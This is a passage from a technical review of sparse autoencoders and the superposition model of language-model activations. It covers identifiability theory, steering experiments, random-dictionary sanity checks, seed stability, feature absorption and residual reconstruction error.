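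Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of autoencoder recovers the features as they become extremely sparse, because nearly every input with an active feature then has only one. The optimal dictionary is also unique, apart from order, if the number of latents equals the number of features. However, they assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. A space of m dimensions can contain at most 2m such directions, so in 4,096 dimensions the theorem covers superposition of at most 8,192 features, far fewer than most researchers have in mind.

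### Good reconstructions with the wrong directions

An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs so sparse that nearly all the loss comes from cases where only one feature is active. The reconstruction error is then zero if the autoencoder rebuilds each feature direction correctly on its own. With more latents than features, many solutions do this, and some contain none of the true directions.

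Two features in a plane are enough for an example. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), with one active at a time, and give the autoencoder three latents that read and write along

u₁ = (1, 1)/√2, u₂ = (1, −1)/√2, u₃ = (−1, 1)/√2

When the first feature is active with value 1, u₁ and u₂ each have value 0.71 and together rebuild w₁. When the second is active, u₁ and u₃ rebuild w₂. The reconstruction error is always zero, but every latent direction is at least 45 degrees from both true feature directions.

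A sparsity penalty helps here, because this solution uses two latents where the true dictionary would use one. In the tree and sidewalk example, the wrong dictionary was sparser than the true one, so a stronger penalty would favour it more. Too little sparsity can therefore leave features split across latents, while too much can merge them, and researchers do not know the right amount in advance. In a synthetic test reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of 128 features when it could use 20 latents per input, but only 23.4 percent when it could use 50.

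Hierarchies among features create the same pressure to merge them. Peng and colleagues give the example of features for pets, dogs and cats. An input about a dog activates both the pet and the dog feature. An autoencoder with only two latents for these features can learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so that it needs just one latent per input. None of its latents is active for pets in general, so a researcher might conclude that the model has no such feature. According to their theory, the autoencoder should recover the pet feature if it has enough latents and can use enough of them at once.

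Training may also stop short of the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents, in which one latent responds to both features and the other never activates. The loss is well above zero, but adjusting the encoder or decoder alone cannot reduce it without changing which features activate which latents. They show that such stationary points are common and that hierarchies produce many of them, but they do not show how often gradient descent ends up at one.

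In a synthetic test, Tang and colleagues represented 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with each feature active on 1 percent of inputs. A TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents found 85 percent of the feature directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while a ReLU autoencoder found none. However, they compared the directions used to write the features into the activations with the directions the encoder used to read them, so the ReLU autoencoder's decoder may have matched the true directions more closely.

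### A proof that training finds the features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that one training method does recover every feature under suitable conditions. They first show when the dictionary is identifiable, without assuming that the number of features is known. Any rival that satisfies their conditions must either match the true dictionary approximately or split some of its features into several parts that combine to give the original directions. The main conditions are:

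- The number of active features per input stays bounded as n grows.
- A feature's average value, when it is active, is not too small.
- Different feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- For any two features, the fraction of one's active inputs on which the other is also active is well below 1/√n.

The limit on co-occurrence is very strict for language. With a million features, the limit of 1/√n is 0.1 percent. Independent features could easily stay below this, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would exceed it if even 1 percent of the inputs that activated it also activated a feature for San Francisco. In a simulation with 256 features, where the limit is about 6 percent, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

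The training theorem also requires random feature directions and features that occur with roughly similar frequencies. It covers a simplified algorithm in which every latent has the same fixed negative offset, which keeps it active on only a small fraction of inputs. The latents learn independently, and the theorem needs enough of them that some start close to each feature. With three equally strong active features per input, that is about n³ latents for n features, or a billion for 1,000 features. Simulations succeeded with only a few latents per feature, probably because ordinary training discourages several latents from learning the same feature. The proof therefore shows that identification in superposition is possible, but it does not explain why ordinary sparse autoencoders would achieve it on a language model.

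Other identifiability theorems do not apply to superposition. Klindt and colleagues base their claim that training makes representations linear on a theorem about classifiers by Reizinger and colleagues. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, so it cannot show that a dictionary with more features than dimensions is identifiable.

### Which assumptions researchers can check

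Shi and colleagues argue that a positive theorem applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold or another result shows that it tolerates their violation. The easiest assumption to check is that the remainder is small, because researchers can measure reconstruction error on activations not used for training. The exact uniqueness theorems assume no remainder, so they do not apply to a real model if any error persists.

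The conditions on W are harder to check because researchers can examine only the learned dictionary. They can find its most similar pairs of directions, but if an autoencoder has merged two overlapping features, its directions might look less similar to each other than those in the true dictionary. The number of active latents also depends partly on the penalty or limit that researchers chose. Varying that setting shows which directions stay the same, but not how many features are truly active.

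Measuring co-occurrence between latents raises the same problem, because two merged features appear as one latent and the measurement misses their co-occurrence. Labelled text gives a more independent check. If 30 percent of passages about one topic also concern another, and the model represents both topics as features, Chen and colleagues' condition fails regardless of what the autoencoder has learned.

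Researchers can also train several autoencoders from different random starts and compare the dictionaries they learn. If the dictionaries differ, either the data do not determine a unique dictionary under the training objective or training has failed to find it. Matching dictionaries may still all contain one direction that combines two features. For a suspected pair, such as tree and sidewalk, researchers can write texts that contain only one of the two and check whether the latent responds differently to each. These texts supply a combination that was missing from the data, but only for pairs that someone has thought to test.

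## What sparse autoencoders show about language models

Researchers have tested the projection model on language models mainly by training sparse autoencoders and examining their latents. The results are mixed, partly because a latent can have a clear description without matching any of the language model's features, and an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using directions that don't match those features.

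### Five claims about a feature

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The feature is present | Some readout of the activation predicts the property better than a guess made without the activation |
| It is readable | A stated type of readout recovers its value to within a stated error |
| Its direction is correctly identified | The learned direction is the model's own, apart from order and scale |
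| The code can stand in for the activation | The model behaves the same when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| The model uses the feature | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the researchers propose |

Shi and colleagues use a similar scale, whose sixth and highest claim is that an explanation built from features correctly predicts the results of new interventions. A later claim can be true of a feature even when some earlier ones are not. For example, adding a vector can change a model's behaviour even if that vector mixes several features.

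The projection model depends most on identifying particular directions. A network could store thousands of readable properties in many different formats, so researchers have to find those directions to show that its activations are sums of them.

### From 512 neurons to a production model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents. The researchers studied one set of 4,096 latents closely and argued that a typical latent was interpretable, unlike many of the neurons. They preferred a one-step encoder partly because a stronger solver might recover features that the model cannot access. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

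In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. They called a latent dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
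| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. Sums of a few hundred directions from a pool of millions can therefore approximate Sonnet's activations, much as the projection model predicts. However, the number of active latents partly reflects the training penalty.

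Many latents were easy to describe. One activated on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to misspelled variable names in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a misspelling in English prose. Most latents were not copies of single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

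These results show that the properties are present, but they are weaker evidence that the latents detect them reliably. Templeton and colleagues could check that the bridge was under discussion when its latent was strongly active, but they found it hard to measure how often a latent is active when its property is present. A clear description of a latent also does not show that it corresponds to a single feature, because a mixture of features that usually occur together can be described clearly too.

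A study of network similarity by Liu and colleagues adds indirect support. They trained autoencoders on pairs of pretrained models and found that the latents matched across models better than the raw activations did. We would expect this if the models share features but store them along different overlapping directions, although other explanations are possible.

### Interventions that change behaviour

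To test whether Sonnet uses the latents, Templeton and colleagues fixed individual latents at chosen values while the model ran. When they set a latent for addition to five times its usual maximum, the model output that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. Setting the coding-error latent to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without its bug. The researchers had based their descriptions of the latents on inputs that activated them, and they intervened on inputs that did not, so the interventions were new tests of the descriptions.

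These examples are good evidence that those directions can influence the model, but Shi and colleagues point out that they are selected successes, with strengths tuned by hand. Values several times the normal maximum may also push activations far outside their usual range.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, had a better control. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the activations of Pythia-70M, using examples in which gender predicted profession perfectly. An annotator then read descriptions of the 67 latents that most affected the classifier and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent. Switching off 55 random latents instead left it at 24.4 percent.

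Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which Makelov and colleagues edited a direction with two parts. One part carried information about the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

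Latents have also done poorly in broad comparisons of steering methods. Wu and colleagues tested methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models and scored each method from 0 to 2. On this test, Shi and colleagues report scores of 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept, and 0.165 for latents. Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better results from latents by using labelled data to choose them. The low score therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose latents, and it is weak evidence about whether activations have the form Wz + e.

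### Why a count of latents is not a count of features

As the dictionaries trained on Sonnet grew, their number of live latents rose from about 1 million to 12 million. The larger dictionaries may have found features that the smaller ones missed, but the count can also grow when there are no new features to find.

In an extreme example by Makelov and colleagues, reported by Shi and colleagues, data in 100 dimensions came from two equally common clusters, so there were only two features to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two, for a wide range of sparsity penalties. Braun and colleagues found that a dictionary for a language model used 593 latents for a single direction, although changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token.

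Latents can also be combinations of parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, and explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. This suggests that many of the original latents are built from a smaller set of parts, although the experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses those parts. Counting each combination as a separate feature would make the count too high. Merged features, like the "pet plus dog" latent described earlier, have the opposite effect. We cannot compare the 12 million live latents found in Sonnet with m because Anthropic did not publish the model's width.

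Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives less weight to rarely used latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all latent activity, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97 percent of the activity and the others for 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer in toy networks. For a language model, F still depends on the autoencoder. Splitting one latent into two raises F, and a million rare features that together account for little activity would barely change it. F is a useful measure of how widely activity is spread over the latents, but it is not an estimate of n.

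### Dictionaries with random directions

If an autoencoder must find real features to score well on standard metrics, one prevented from learning directions should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One control kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same for the encoder. A third let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

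| Test | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single latent classifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing latents changes one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third control is less random than it sounds because it leaves the decoder directions plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Fixing the decoder directions completely reduced the fact-editing score to about 0.6 and, for one type of autoencoder, lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58.

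On the single-concept test, however, completely fixed directions scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A high score on this test therefore cannot establish that a dictionary has identified the model's features. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

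Defenders can also point to tests that distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe one by Makelov and colleagues, who edited a few latents to try to control which of two names GPT-2 small would use to complete a sentence. A dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

These results weaken one argument for the projection model. Sparse sums of random directions explained 58 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations, so only the improvement from 58 to 85 percent can count as evidence that the learned directions are special. The results are not evidence against the projection model itself, because they don't change what is in the activations.

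### Randomly initialised transformers

Another control is to train an ordinary autoencoder on a randomly initialised transformer. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues found that several average scores, including interpretability scores, were similar for trained and randomly initialised models. A random transformer still gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond to one word or a few related ones and have an accurate description. Such a description reflects structure in the text that reaches the activations without any learning by the transformer.

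The problem here also lies with the scores, because other tests do distinguish trained models from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained to predict chess moves, where researchers know the state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed the board from latents that reliably indicated particular board properties, with a score of 0.85. The same procedure scored 0.01 on a random transformer. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the autoencoder had recovered much, but not all, of the board information that was readable from the activations.

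### Different seeds, similar subspaces

Reproducibility also separates trained models from random ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of at least one latent in that run.

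About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score well.

The stable latents are some of the best evidence that GPT-2 represents more directions than it has dimensions. About 8,500 of the 16,384 latents (52%) are stable, or about 11 for each of the model's 768 dimensions. They also carry most of the information that matters for reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. But a stable latent can still be a mixture of features, and a few hundred features could produce thousands of stable latents if each common combination had its own.

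The unstable latents are active less often, and their descriptions more often concern word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents occupied a similar part of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. They suggest that different runs represent the same subspace with different axes.

To show how this could happen, they generated data with 80 features in general directions and 20 features in a single plane, all within 32 dimensions. The autoencoders almost always recovered the 80, but the learned versions of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The identification theorems explain this difference, because they require any 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

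The unstable directions in GPT-2 occupied a subspace with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the layer's width, or more than 450 dimensions, by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used. Agreement on such a large subspace is a much weaker result than agreement on a few dimensions would be.

The training method also affects stability. With a conventional penalty on latent values, only 0.3 percent of latents were unstable, but the explained variance was 0.83 instead of 0.89. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that initialisation and regularisation determine whether runs agree on single directions but matter less for whether they agree on subspaces.

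Instability is therefore mainly evidence against treating one run's latents as the model's features. If the language model used whole subspaces as its units, instability would also be evidence against the version of the projection model in which each feature has a single direction, but it is compatible with the version in which each feature has a small subspace.

### General latents that fail to fire

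A latent for a general property sometimes stays at zero on inputs that clearly have the property. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because a more specific latent is active in place of the general one. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Gemma-2-2B in which one latent responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points, whereas removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

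The cause is the same as in the tree and sidewalk example. When a general feature and a specific one are active together, one latent along the sum of their directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents, so training favours turning the general latent off.

Absorption limits readability because someone monitoring only the general latent would miss every case that a specific latent had absorbed, even if the general latent was always right when active. Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 35 percent, but that figure depends on thresholds they chose by hand, and they tested only features for first letters.

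Absorption is a failure of the training method. It can occur even when the two feature directions are perpendicular, so it does not require superposition, and the activation can still be exactly the sum that the projection model describes. Some newer autoencoders reduce absorption by training the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages general latents to stay active. Shi and colleagues note that this builds a hierarchy into the dictionary but does not show that the model has the same hierarchy.

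### What dictionaries leave unexplained

The projection model requires the remainder e to be small, so errors that persist in the best dictionaries are a more direct challenge. Researchers sometimes call the unexplained part of an activation dark matter. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues fitted the following formula to dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where q is the number of latents:

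unexplained fraction ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 q^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31 percent unexplained for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for about a million. If it can be extrapolated to much larger dictionaries, about 19 percent would remain unexplained however many latents they had, though a better training method could change the constant.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Predicting the error vector itself worked less well, with an average R² across coordinates of 0.15 to 0.72. Large dictionaries also tended to make their largest errors on the same tokens as small ones.

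Missing features, or dense features that a sparse code represents poorly, could produce this pattern. The autoencoder can also cause it. If it shrank every activation h by 10 percent, the error would be h/10, which a linear function predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues tried to separate these sources, but their method assumes that a linear function cannot predict the error introduced by the autoencoder.

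Marks and colleagues explained specific behaviours with small circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. Removing the residual-stream reconstruction errors from those circuits severely disrupted the model, so those reconstructions could not replace the activations on their own.

A component that carries little of the variance can still have a large effect. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into two parts, one of which typically carried only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped that part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the other part. An autoencoder that explained 80 percent of the variance could therefore miss anywhere from almost none to most of what matters for a particular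 behaviour.

The part of an activation that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct is the strongest evidence here against a complete projection model, in which sparse features account for nearly all of an activation, though it is weaker evidence against a partial model. Defenders of the complete model can reasonably reply that current dictionaries are too small to contain rare features and that their encoders make avoidable errors, but they have not shown that fixing these problems would leave only a negligible part unexplained.

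### Audits with known features

When researchers generate the features themselves, they can check directly whether an autoencoder recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

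When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another type of autoencoder found only three of the 3,200. The test was demanding because the data had only 100 dimensions, and the sharp transition described earlier occurs at about 117 for 20 non-negative features out of 3,200. Basis pursuit would therefore usually fail to recover the feature values, even with the true dictionary. TopK's success shows that the data still contained enough information to find the feature directions. The data was built to fit the projection model, so the failures show weaknesses in the other training methods and in explained variance as a measure of success.

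An autoencoder may also find a feature's direction without detecting the feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with some latent's direction. In a well-trained autoencoder, the matching latent was never active for 2 of the 22 features, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

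Opposite pairs of features account for some of these cases. If two features have directions w and −w, a latent with direction w matches both when the sign is ignored. Because latent values cannot be negative, that latent stays at zero when the second feature is active. Subtracting its direction still increases the second feature, so the latent can be used to steer that feature but not to detect it. Checking the sign and the latent's activity would expose the problem, so it is largely a fault of the matching rule. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and in the poorly trained autoencoder, other latents also took the place of the matching ones, which is a fault of training. Bal's small check of a published GPT-2 dictionary matched 7 of 83 concepts under a looser threshold, and one of the seven latents was never active for its concept.

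Chanin audited the tests, again using known features. One common test measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Shi and colleagues report that 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher on this test than an ideal dictionary, which contained only true directions and returned their exact values. A poor score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the wrong features.

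### When two latents are the same feature

Claims about seeds, splitting and recovery all depend on deciding whether two latents match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three criteria for a match: similar directions, activity on the same inputs, and similar effects on the model's output.

These criteria can disagree completely, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly. If an autoencoder splits a feature into one latent for news reports and another for novels, the two latents can have identical directions but never be active together. Two latents for features that always occur together, such as the tree and the sidewalk, can be active on the same inputs but have perpendicular directions.

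Splitting also lowers the score for shared activity. Suppose one autoencoder has a single latent for a feature and another divides it among four latents, each with a quarter of the squared activity. Suvorikova and colleagues show that each of the four then has an activity similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the original. None of them would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, although together they cover the feature completely. The researchers therefore compare whole dictionaries by distributing each latent's activity among its possible counterparts, so that one latent can match several.

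The 52 percent of latents counted as stable in GPT-2 have similar directions across training runs. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees, and two latents that meet it could still be active on different inputs. Showing that the runs found the same features would also require comparing when the latents are active and how they affect the output.
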